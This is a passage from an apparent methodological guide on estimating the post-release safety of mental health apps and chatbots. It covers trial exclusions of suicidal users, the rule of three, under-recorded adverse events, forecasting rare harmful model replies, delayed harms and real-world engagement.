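The range of 60 to 90 percent is a share of trials, not of people, and a trial can have a rule against suicide risk but turn away very few applicants because of it. The range is also wide, so the table gives separate counts. Three are from Lorenzo-Luaces, Johns and Keefe (2018), in *The Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials of Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. The others are from *Efficacy of Virtual Care for Depressive Disorders*, a review of remote treatment, and from Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*, a review of trials in young people.

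| Depression trials | Trials excluding people for suicide risk |
|---|---|
| Self-guided online therapy | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Face-to-face psychotherapy | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Antidepressants | 128 of 170 (75%) |
| Virtual care | 24 of 24, for acute risk |
| Any treatment, age 18 or under | 49 of 89 (55%), including risk of self-harm |

So digital trials are not unusual in excluding these people. But after release, anyone can download an app, while a patient usually needs a prescription for an antidepressant, which gives a doctor at least one chance to notice the risk.

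Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues also checked whether online therapy looked more effective in trials with stricter entry criteria, and found no sign that it did. This is mildly reassuring about these programs' benefit, although 21 trials are too few to rule out a modest effect of the criteria. It is little evidence about safety, because they compared average depression scores, which can hide uncommon harms.

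The Woebot trial is a typical example of exclusion in a chatbot study. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, enrolled 160 adults for two weeks, with about half using the generative version and the rest an older one with scripted replies. They excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. They recorded no serious adverse events, but software designed to detect clear intent to harm oneself or others flagged messages from about a quarter of the people using the generative version. Some of these were probably false alarms, but people can also become suicidal after passing the screening.

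Other teams have been stricter. A pilot of Ash, another therapy chatbot, left out 540 of 845 people on clinical criteria.

### Calculating the expected harm after release

To estimate the effect of the missing people, a reviewer can divide future users into groups. Each group has a share of all users, *s*, and a rate of harm, *r*. The expected rate of harm among all users is the sum of each share times its rate:

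expected harm = *s*₁ × *r*₁ + *s*₂ × *r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ × *r*ₙ

The shares must add up to 1, and the groups must not overlap.

Suppose a study finds that 0.1 percent of participants come to serious harm, but it excluded a high-risk group that makes up 5 percent of real users and in which the rate would have been 4 percent.

| Group | Share of users | Rate of harm | Contribution | Cases per 100,000 users |
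|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the participants | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 95 |
| Excluded from the study | 5% | 4% | 0.200% | 200 |
| All users | 100% | | 0.295% | 295 |

The expected rate is about three times the study's figure, even though the study measured its participants correctly and the product is the same. Two thirds of the harm falls on 5% of users.

The reviewer can also work backward from the highest overall rate they would accept. If that rate is 0.2 percent, people like the participants contribute 0.095 percentage points, which leaves 0.105 for the excluded group. Dividing 0.105 by the group's 5 percent share of users gives a limit of 2.1 percent within that group. The reviewer can then ask clinicians whether the rate among high-risk users could plausibly exceed 2.1 percent.

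### Why reweighting needs participants from every group

When a study has too few people from some group, a reviewer can often correct for it by reweighting the results so that the sample matches the expected users. Each participant's result gets a weight equal to their group's share of users divided by its share of participants.

For example, *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation* reports a trial of a self-help app in which 70 percent of participants were female, which is common in mental health trials. If a trial of 1,000 people had the same proportion, and 7 of 700 women and 6 of 300 men came to harm, the overall rate would be 1.3 percent. If half of future users will be men, each man in the trial gets a weight of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and each woman gets 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. These weights raise the rate to 1.5 percent.

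This works because the 300 men provide an estimate of the rate among men. It still assumes these men resemble those who will use the product, which may be wrong if, say, only unusually cautious men join trials. It also makes the result less certain, because more of it depends on six cases. If a group has only three participants, one bad outcome can change its estimated rate from zero to 33 percent, and a large weight magnifies that error.

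If a group has no participants, its weight can't be calculated, because that would require dividing by zero. The study also contains no observations of harm or safety in that group to give more weight to. A statistician could extend a trend from the milder cases in the study to the severe cases outside it, but would have to assume that the trend continues.

The two trials of the suicide course show how risky that assumption can be. In the Netherlands, 35 percent of people who took the course improved substantially, compared with 21 percent on a waiting list. In Australia, where participants were more severely ill, the course did no better than a control program about healthy living. Severity may not be the reason, because the Australian control group got a full program and the same safety monitoring as the people who took the course. According to the Australian researchers, the Dutch course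 had worked better for people with more severe suicidal thoughts, while theirs worked better for people whose suicidal thoughts had started more recently. Someone with only the Dutch results would probably have predicted a benefit in Australia.

Without participants from the excluded group, a reviewer can still set bounds on the overall rate, because the rate in that group must lie between 0 and 100 percent. In the example above, this puts the overall rate between 0.095 and 5.095 percent, a range too wide to be much use. The range narrows if the excluded group is a smaller share of users. If effective screening after release cut that share to 0.5 percent, the overall rate could not exceed about 0.6 percent.

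The alternative is to estimate the share of users who have thoughts of suicide or self-harm from evidence outside the study. For example, Glasner, Michero and Stewart tested a wellness chatbot called Sona without excluding people for suicide risk (*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, 2026). Of the 624 adults in their first group, 13 percent reported that in the past two weeks they had thought they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves. In a second group of 650, limited to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5 percent did. Both groups came from online research panels, so they may differ from people who would seek out such an app.

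The share of people and the rate of harm it is multiplied by must describe the same group. Glasner and colleagues' question also picks up passing thoughts of death, and many of the people who answered yes could probably have joined the Woebot trial. It would be a mistake to multiply their 13 percent by a rate of harm taken from people with a plan to kill themselves.

In the Dutch trial, 11 of 236 participants (4.7 percent) reported a suicide attempt over six weeks. If 5 percent of 100,000 users were like them, a rough estimate would be 230 attempts in six weeks. Many of these would happen without the product too. In the trial, seven of the 11 people who reported an attempt were on the waiting list, and four had the course. The developer would still need a plan for responding to attempts.

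### Whether studies should exclude people at high risk

Researchers have good reasons to turn people away. A new treatment may not work, and someone in danger should get help that is known to work. Hudson and colleagues argue that excluding young people is often safest when another treatment would serve them better. They also note that ethics committees may put more weight on containing risk than on learning how a treatment performs, and so may push researchers toward stricter criteria.

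Even so, the result does not apply to the people the trial turned away. A developer who relies on that defense should keep the same exclusions after release, which is difficult. A trial can have a clinician interview each applicant, but an app usually has only a question at sign-up, and someone it refuses can try again with a different answer. The excluded people may also have the most reason to want the product. The Tessa trial, for instance, screened out people who already had an eating disorder.

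The other option is to include people at higher risk and watch them closely. Jaroszewski and colleagues examined a trial of a smartphone program for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Suicidal thoughts are common in people with the disorder. Of 107 people screened, the researchers turned away only four for active suicidal thoughts in the past month. Among the 80 who took part, about 40 percent had experienced active suicidal thoughts at some time in their lives, and 10 percent had attempted suicide.

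Participants answered a short survey in the app every week, and a worrying answer alerted a clinician. Eleven people triggered 12 alerts. The clinicians reached all but one of these people, usually within hours, and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk. They withdrew the remaining person from the trial. During the trial, 42.5 percent of participants reported at least once that life felt empty or that they were thinking about death or suicide, but nobody reported an attempt.

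The trial is decent evidence that people with a history of suicidal thoughts can take part in this kind of study, but weaker evidence that the program is safe for them. Participants skipped more than a quarter of the weekly surveys, and with only 80 people, the true rate of attempts could be almost 4 percent. The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal at the start, so it provides no evidence about them.

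The Australian trial did include such people. Twelve people in the course group and 11 in the control group attempted suicide, so there is no sign that the course caused attempts. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase, especially with so many people lost to follow-up.

Including high-risk people in a trial also means adding staff. In the Australian trial, 96 participants were flagged for a call from the crisis line because of their answers, 59 of them in the course group. The Dutch researchers phoned 50 people and contacted the family doctors of 12. These trials therefore support offering the course to people with suicidal thoughts when someone will call them if they get worse.

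Such calls may work less well in ordinary use. In the Sona study, clinicians began trying to reach people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but reached only 31 percent of those with alerts in the first group and 42 percent in the second. The contact rate was far higher in the trial of the program for body dysmorphic disorder, perhaps because each participant had a coach and had already spoken to the study's clinicians. A reviewer who plans to rely on phone calls after release should assume a contact rate closer to Sona's.

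### Minors and untested uses

The Woebot and Sona studies and the Therabot trial enrolled only adults. Minors are therefore another group with no participants, and reweighting the adult results can't cover them. An age limit in the terms of use reduces the share of users who are minors only if the developer enforces it.

Many trials of depression treatments for young people exclude those at highest risk. Hudson and colleagues reviewed 89 such trials, 49 of which excluded people for suicide or self-harm risk. Of those 49, 26 did not report how many people they excluded for this reason, and the other 23 excluded between 0 and 37 percent. According to research they cite, 38 to 50 percent of adolescents with major depression have recurrent suicidal thoughts, so a strict rule could exclude a large share of the people the treatment is for. Only 36 of the 89 trials reported monitoring this risk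 during the study. But three trials specifically recruited adolescents with suicidal thoughts or intent, and two of those excluded nobody for risk, so it is possible to study them.

A product can also reach an untested group when people use it for something its developer never studied, as happens with general-purpose chatbots. In surveys cited by Olisaeloka and colleagues, up to one in five American adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice. Among American adults with mental health conditions who used large language models, nearly half had sought psychological support from them. A safety study of the same chatbots answering office workers' questions would not cover this use, even if its participants matched the public in age, sex and health.

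The formula still applies if the reviewer defines groups by purpose as well as by person. Surveys and usage logs can supply the shares, but the rates are much harder to find. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which families or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. In one case, a teenager died after months of conversations with a chatbot. Such reports are a reason to look for the harm, but they don't show how common it is, because journalists choose striking cases and nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. To get a rate, the developer would have to study people who use the chatbot for support.

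## Work out what harm the study could have detected

Even a study of the right people can miss a harm that is rare or slow to appear. Reports of small studies often state that no serious adverse events occurred, but that can be true of a dangerous product if few people used it or they used it only briefly. A reviewer can calculate how much harm the study could have missed.

### The rule of three

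Suppose a product harms each user with probability *p*. One user then escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*. If what happens to one user has no bearing on the others, all *n* users escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate of harm that fits reasonably well with a study that saw none, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

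*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This approximation is called the rule of three. If no harm occurs in *n* independent cases, the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, at least 95% of studies this size would include at least one harmful case.

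Even if none of the 106 people given Therabot had experienced a particular harm, its true rate could still be 2.8 percent, or 2,800 cases in a release to 100,000 people. The real figure may be far lower, but the study alone can't show that. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, about 90 percent of studies with 106 users would find no cases (0.999¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.90).

| Users, none harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of missing a harm that strikes 1 in 1,000 |
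|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 106 | 2.8% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Less than 0.01% |

The 3 becomes 4.7 if the study had one case and 6.3 if it had two. One case among 106 users is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 4.5 percent.

The rule works best for harms that almost never happen without the product. Some people with depression get worse whatever they use, so a study of them will rarely see zero cases. The reviewer then has to compare users with a control group, which takes many more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group, more than 20 times as many as the Therabot trial had.

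### When cases are not independent

Counting messages instead of users can overstate a chatbot study's ability to detect harm, because messages from the same person are alike in many ways. The Therabot group sent about 26,000 messages. If none of the replies had caused a certain harm, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 8,700 replies. But someone who never mentions suicide can send 1,000 messages without testing how the chatbot responds to it.

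Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of messages by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of messages per person. The correlation *ρ* measures how similar one person's messages are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' messages to 1 if they all carry the same risk. With 260 messages per person and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 26,000 messages give about as much information as 970 independent ones. The highest plausible rate rises to 0.3 percent of replies, about 27 times the first estimate. *ρ* is usually unknown, so a reviewer should try several values.

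Users can also share a cause of harm, such as a faulty update that disables a chatbot's crisis detection for everyone at once. A study of 10,000 people who all used the chatbot in one month without such a fault provides very little evidence about how often these faults happen.

### Whether the study would have recorded the harm

The rule of three assumes that the study would have recorded any harm that occurred. Many studies of digital mental health programs don't meet this condition. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies, eight of which had collected no safety data. Three of the seven studies that reported no adverse events were among those eight.

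In their discussion, Taher and colleagues write that all seven studies described events that should have counted as adverse. Their detailed results support this for only two. In one, some participants' symptoms got worse. In the other, a trial of an online insomnia course, treatment led to a sustained increase in mania. The reviewers also found unlabeled adverse events in five other studies, including worsening symptoms and changes in medication.

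The insomnia trial shows how an incorrect zero can mislead. It gave the course to 1,891 people, so a reviewer who trusted the zero would put the rate of harm below 0.16 percent. But that figure would not cover mania, one of the harms a reviewer would most want to know about.

A report can also be accurate about serious harm and still leave out a useful comparison. In a trial of a therapist-guided program for body dysmorphic disorder, 15 of 47 users had mild adverse events such as increased anxiety, compared with 6 of 47 people in the control group. The researchers called the program safe because they found no serious events. Most of the mild events had passed within three months, so that conclusion may be fair, but the program probably caused some distress.

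Reasons for dropping out can also reveal harm. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined 23 registered trials. Only six reported any adverse events in their main results. Some of the others listed reasons for dropout that would have qualified as adverse events, even serious ones. In five trials that reported no adverse events, more people dropped out of the digital program than out of the control group. They may simply have been bored, but a reviewer should ask why they left.

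The rule of three can allow for incomplete recording. If a study records a fraction *d* of the harms that occur, the highest plausible rate becomes about 3/(*d* × *n*). For 106 users, recording half of the harms raises that rate from 2.8 to about 5.6 percent. If nobody was recording harms, the study sets no upper limit on the rate.

Experts have since tried to agree on what trials should record. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* (Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2024), 20 specialists in digital mental health answered up to three rounds of questions. At least 80 percent agreed on 41 of 64 statements, and the researchers drew ten recommendations from these.

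The usual definition of a serious adverse event comes from drug trials and covers death, hospital admission, disability and birth defects. The specialists wanted to add suicide attempts and increased self-harm, even if the person doesn't go to the hospital, and any harm that lasts longer than six months. Most thought that brief distress from discussing painful experiences is part of therapy, so researchers should monitor it but not count it as an adverse event. They disagreed about other cases, such as triggering a panic attack, which half of them said was not a serious event. All of them wanted journals to require consistent reporting, but their recommendations aren't binding, so a reviewer still has to check what each study counted, how often staff asked participants about it and whether they asked those who dropped out.

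### Forecasting rare replies from a small test

A developer who tests a language model on 1,000 queries and sees no dangerous replies can conclude only that the rate of such replies is probably below 0.3 percent. That result is not very reassuring if the public will send millions of queries. If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous reply, the test would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding none, but at least one would be almost certain after 10 million queries.

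Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query. A model can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and then explain it once. The researchers therefore estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behavior, even if it has not done so yet. Their method has four steps:

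1. Estimate this probability, *p*, for every test query, by generating many replies or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
2. Pick out the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Draw the best straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

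The extended line predicts how dangerous the worst of, say, 100,000 queries will be. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The researchers can also estimate the chance of at least one bad reply in *n* queries:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

This resembles the formula behind the rule of three, except that each query has its own probability.

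Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72 percent across a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a product look safer than it is.

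A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. The bigger problem is that the forecast assumes people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, only more of them. People who want dangerous instructions will change their wording until something works, and others will find uses that the developer never tested. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. The researchers checked it on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, using queries written by another model. They expect it to work for much larger deployments but have not shown this.

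The method also treats each query separately, so it can't predict a harm that builds up over weeks of use.

### Harm that takes time to appear

Researchers often measure exposure in person-months, the number of people multiplied by the months each one used the product. By this measure, a study of 1,200 people for one month has the same exposure as a study of 100 people for 12 months. The two studies are equally informative only if the risk is the same every month.

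Suppose instead that the risk is 0.1 percent in the first month, 0.2 percent in the second and so on, up to 1.2 percent in the twelfth. The one-month study would have 1.2 cases on average, and a 30 percent chance of having none. The year-long study would average about 7.5. A reviewer who assumed that the first month's risk stayed constant would predict that 1.2 percent of users are harmed in a year, when the true figure is about 7.5 percent. Adding more people to the one-month study would give a more precise estimate of the first month's risk but no information about the twelfth's.

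For example, coronary stents, which hold open the arteries that supply the heart, can cause delayed harm. Tissue often grew over the original bare metal stents and narrowed the artery again, so manufacturers developed drug-eluting stents, which release a drug that slows this growth. But the tissue also separates the metal from the blood. If it grows too slowly, a clot can form on the stent long after the operation and cause a heart attack.

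NEJM Clinician describes an analysis of 14 randomized trials with 6,675 patients, in which clots were no more common with drug-eluting stents than with bare metal ones in the first 30 days (4.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 patients). The first drug-eluting stents reached the American market in 2003 and 2004, after trials in low-risk patients. *Late adverse events after drug-eluting stent implantation* reports that analyses of those trials' longer-term results did not link the stents to harm until 2006, and that the harm occurred more than nine months after the operation.

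That September, FDA (2006) acknowledged data suggesting a small increase in deaths and heart attacks, and it later asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. Health Imaging's *FDA weighs in on risks of DES* reported that an FDA reviewer had concluded that the stents caused slightly more clots, starting a year after the operation, but that the extra clots had not led to more deaths or heart attacks. The reviewer called for larger trials before approval and yearly follow-up for five years. BioWorld noted that there were no data beyond three years at the time.

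Later data from Sweden's national registry made the timing of clots clearer. *Stent thrombosis rates the first year and beyond* (Varenhorst, Lindholm and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 207,291 stents implanted between 2007 and early 2014, of which about 1.1 percent developed a confirmed clot. The table gives the risk of a clot relative to bare metal stents, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Type of stent | First year | After the first year |
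|---|---|---|
| Older drug-eluting stents | 0.56 (0.46–0.67) | 1.82 (1.47–2.25) |
| Newer drug-eluting stents | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 1.21 (0.94–1.56) |

A one-year study of the older stents would therefore have found 44 percent fewer clots than with bare-metal stents, and a reviewer might reasonably have concluded that they were safer. After the first year, the risk of clots was 82 percent higher than with bare metal. The newer stents kept the early advantage without a clear increase in risk later.

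Doctors chose which stent each patient got, so the groups differed, although the researchers adjusted for many of the differences. The registry also did not record how long patients took anti-clotting drugs, and stopping these drugs early is the most important risk factor for a clot, according to *Bare-metal stent thrombosis two decades after stenting*. The same report notes that the older drug-eluting stents and bare metal stents had similar total numbers of clots over five years. The older stents were therefore not a disaster, but patients and doctors needed to know that the danger continued after the first year.

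The right length of follow-up depends on the product. A reviewer should ask how the product could cause harm and how long that harm would take to appear. With stents, tissue grew slowly, which was a reason to keep monitoring patients after the first year.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Emotional dependence on a chatbot might also take months to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for it. The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Weekly questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot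 and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the study, socialized less and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. The differences were small. Each standard deviation of additional daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale. People assigned to voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those assigned to text, but this advantage faded with heavier use.

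The researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so these results can't show that heavy use caused the problems. People who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

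The study could also have missed delayed harm for other reasons. Participants first answered the questions about dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that developed in that week became part of the starting score. The final results include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers removed people who skipped the daily task three days in a row or missed questionnaires, and some of those people may have stopped because the conversations upset them. The heaviest user averaged just 28 minutes a day.

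A companion paper shows why the missing heavy users matter. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to classify more than 3 million real conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional content. A trial of 981 people may include few of these users. Even if none of the 981 had suffered a serious harm, by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so that rate would mean about 1.2 million people harmed, assuming users resembled the participants.

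Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. This is a better way to study long and heavy use, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what the chatbot caused.

### Simulating months of conversation

The chatbot's behavior may also change as a conversation gets longer, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Testing this on people in crisis would be slow and dangerous, so *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people instead.

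The researchers started with real chatbot histories from 22 volunteers, each covering at least six months. A language model condensed these into summaries of each person's life and concerns. The researchers then varied the tone and knowledge of health to turn the 22 histories into 1,584 simulated users. A second model played each user in 60 sessions with an assistant that could remember earlier sessions. The assistant was Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, with a memory system based on descriptions of those in commercial chatbots.

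Halfway through, the simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some runs the user never mentioned it again, and in others the user came back to it up to three times. Control runs had no crisis. In all, the researchers ran 14,256 simulations. Language models then judged the assistant's advice using criteria the researchers had developed with three clinicians.

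Plainly bad advice was rare, appearing in about 2 percent of the sessions the researchers assessed after a crisis. Poor timing was more common. After a crisis, 7.4 percent of the assistant's advice came too early, compared with 2.3 percent in matched calm stretches of conversation. Urging long-term plans on someone still in distress is one example of advice that came too early.

The assistant also left out support that the clinicians expected, most often checking on the user later or helping to plan the next steps.

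| Crisis | Sessions missing expected support, user never returned to the crisis | Sessions missing expected support, user returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |

A test of single replies would probably miss much of this, because a reply can look kind and sensible on its own even if the assistant never asks about the crisis again.

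All 14,256 simulations come from the histories of 22 people, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Min and colleagues allowed for this by comparing results user by user. But if 1 person in 20 has a circumstance that would make the assistant fail badly, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 22 had it. The results may also differ for ChatGPT or other commercial products, which the researchers did not test.

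Simulated users can't come to harm, so the study can't measure how often real users would be harmed, and it can't replace a long study of real people. A developer could still use the method before release to find and fix faults that appear only after many sessions, and to decide what a long human study should measure.

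## Estimate how people will use it when no study prompts them

A study also changes how much people use the product. Before someone joins a trial of an online program, a coordinator may phone to explain it and ask them to commit to finishing. Researchers then send reminders and questionnaires, and often pay people to answer. Even an unpaid questionnaire reminds people that the program exists. Most of this stops after release.

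*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) adds that trials tend to attract people who are unusually likely to stick with a digital program, so even a trial that sent no reminders could overestimate ordinary use.

Payment also seems to affect retention. *College Community–Based Physical Activity Support at a Public University* cites a review of 62 health app studies in which retention was 10 times less likely if participants weren't paid, though studies that pay probably differ in other ways. *Incentivising participation in mental health app research* (Bear, Money and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that offered 3,794 people aged 16 to 22 up to £60 in vouchers, half for answering questionnaires and half for earning badges in the app. Still, 21 percent never set up an account, and about half missed the three-month questionnaire. Interviews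 with 29 participants suggested that money could get people to sign up, but that they kept using the app only if they found it useful.

### Why the amount of use affects safety

Lower use can make a product safer or less safe. If the product causes harm, for example by giving bad advice, people who use it less have fewer chances to be harmed. But a product meant to prevent harm can protect only the people who use it, so a feature that detects suicidal messages can't help someone who has deleted the app.

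Suppose 80 percent of a study's participants use an app every week, and its crisis feature responds correctly to 90 percent of their crises. The feature then catches 72 percent of all crises in the study. If only 10 percent of people still use the app some months after release, the same software catches 9 percent.

Even 9 percent may be too high, because it assumes that people in a crisis are as likely as anyone else to be using the app. *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App* cites a review that included 19 studies comparing symptom severity with recorded use. Most found that people with worse symptoms used the program less, though other findings are mixed. People who stop using an app also tend to stop answering questionnaires, so nobody sees whether they get worse.

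### The same programs inside and outside trials

*Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) provides the most direct evidence. It compared published figures on the use of unguided mental health programs with data on the same programs from a commercial panel that tracks people's online activity. In the 11 comparisons where the published figure came from a study that had recruited participants and assessed them before and after, use in the study was a median of 4.06 times higher than use by the public.

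Three other papers described ordinary users outside any trial. Their usage figures were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27 times the panel's, which suggests that the panel measured use fairly well and that the fourfold gap is real. A reviewer without better data could start by dividing a trial's use by four. But the ratio of trial use to panel use varied widely, with a gap of 4.49 between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it is sensible to also try dividing by two and by eight.

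Over one year, 231 trial participants and 8,391 members of the public signed up for the Australian program myCompass, and both groups saw the same advice on its website about how often to use it. Trial participants used it more by every measure for the first 49 days. They fell into three clusters: people who never started, people who used it about 10 times and people who used it more than 30 times. The public fell into two clusters, with people using it about 2 times in one and about 20 times in the other. Only the heaviest users in the trial came close to following the advice.

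These comparisons are old, and so are the best-known figures on retention. In Baumel and colleagues' app study, which used data from 2017 and 2018, a median of 3.3 percent of new users opened a popular mental health app on the 30th day after installing it. Bear and colleagues were still citing this figure in 2025. It counts only people who opened the app on that day, so it is easy to misread. If everyone who stayed used the app once a week, 3.3 percent opening it on a given day would mean that about 23 percent were still users.

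Fleming, Bavin and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Trial*, reviewed published data on seven self-help programs after release. Between 0.5 and 28.6 percent of users finished the program or kept using it for at least six weeks. The 0.5 percent figure is probably too low, because it counts only people who filled in an optional questionnaire at the start of the last lesson. The table gives some of the other results.

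| Program | Data from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MoodGYM, depression (adolescents) | 2006–2007 | 2.8% completed all five lessons |
| CBTPsych, social anxiety in people who stutter | 2011–2014 | 19.5% completed all seven lessons |
| PTSD Coach, post-traumatic stress | 2011–2014 | 28.6% still used it after three months, 10.6% after a year |
| Happify, mood and anxiety | 2014–2016 | 3.5% of those assessed at the start completed an assessment at six weeks |

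MoodGYM had reduced symptoms in randomized trials, so a program can do well in trials and still get little use after release. The two programs for a specific condition kept more of their users, perhaps because those users had a clearer reason to use them.

### A bipolar disorder app opened to everyone

SIMPLe is an app for people with bipolar disorder. It asks about mood and sleep every day, checks weekly for symptoms of mania and depression, including suicidal thoughts, and sends short messages of advice. In its first study, 36 patients (74 percent) were still active after three months, according to *Patients’ adherence to smartphone apps in the management of bipolar disorder*.

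The developers then offered the app free to Spanish speakers with the disorder. García-Estela, Cantillo and colleagues followed 503 people who enrolled between 2016 and 2018 (*Real-world Implementation of a Smartphone-Based Psychoeducation Program for Bipolar Disorder*, 2022). They found that 22.5 percent never used the app and 6.6 percent used it only occasionally. Among the remaining 357, whom the researchers called regular users, 43 percent were still active after three months and 28 percent after six. That is about 31 percent and 20 percent of everyone who enrolled.

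Even this release kept some study conditions. A psychiatrist reviewed each application, and participants knew that the researchers would contact them again after six months. An app store release would have neither, so use might be even lower.

Sixty percent of the people who used SIMPLe had attempted suicide at least once. A reviewer who relied on the first study to count the weekly check as a safeguard would have overestimated how many of them it still reached.

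### Germany's prescribed apps

Newer retention figures for commercial apps are still low. *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* (2026) reports median retention of under 10 percent after 90 days across health apps in general. Use seems to be much higher when a health service supplies the app.

Germany has the most data on this. Since 2020, its doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe approved health apps, usually for 90 days, and the statutory insurers pay. Patients can also apply to their insurer directly. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, counted about 1.9 million prescriptions and approvals by the end of 2025. Patients activated the app in 82 percent of cases. After the first 90 days, 83 percent of users did not get another prescription, but that figure includes both people who gave up and people who had finished or recovered.

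*Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers* (Höfer, Wasem and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to 2,000 people who had received an activation code for a mental health app, of whom 769 replied. Of those who answered the question, 58 percent reported completing the program and 71 percent using it for at least five weeks. Completion ranged from 44 percent among people aged 18 to 40 to 76 percent among those over 60, so completion is likely to be lower for a product with young users.

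People who gave up after a week were probably less likely to reply. In the worst case, if nobody else had finished, the completion rate would be about 20 percent. Höfer and colleagues cite another insurer's survey of 1,711 people, in which 38 percent had stopped before 90 days and 15 percent within the first month.

For safety, the reasons for stopping may matter more than the totals. Among people who had not finished or were unsure, 56 percent cited a lack of motivation, which can be a symptom of depression, and 44 percent agreed that they had stopped because of an acute phase of their illness. If that is typical, many people stop using these apps just when a crisis feature would be most useful.

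Better data may come from Germany, where rules in force since February 1, 2026 require makers of digital health apps to report how their apps perform in real use (Covington, *Germany changes rules for digital health applications*, 2026). GKV-Spitzenverband expects the first reports from April 2027, covering how long and how often people use each app, their satisfaction and their own ratings of their health. It and the makers' associations object that the reporting is bureaucracy from which nobody will learn anything. But a safety reviewer would probably find the usage figures valuable, since most makers publish nothing comparable.

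### Whether more use leads to better results

A reviewer can't reliably predict a product's benefit after release from its usage data, because the link between use and benefit is weak. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 randomized trials of apps for depression and anxiety. The trials tested 89 associations between a measure of use and a measure of symptoms, and only 16 were statistically significant, all in the expected direction.

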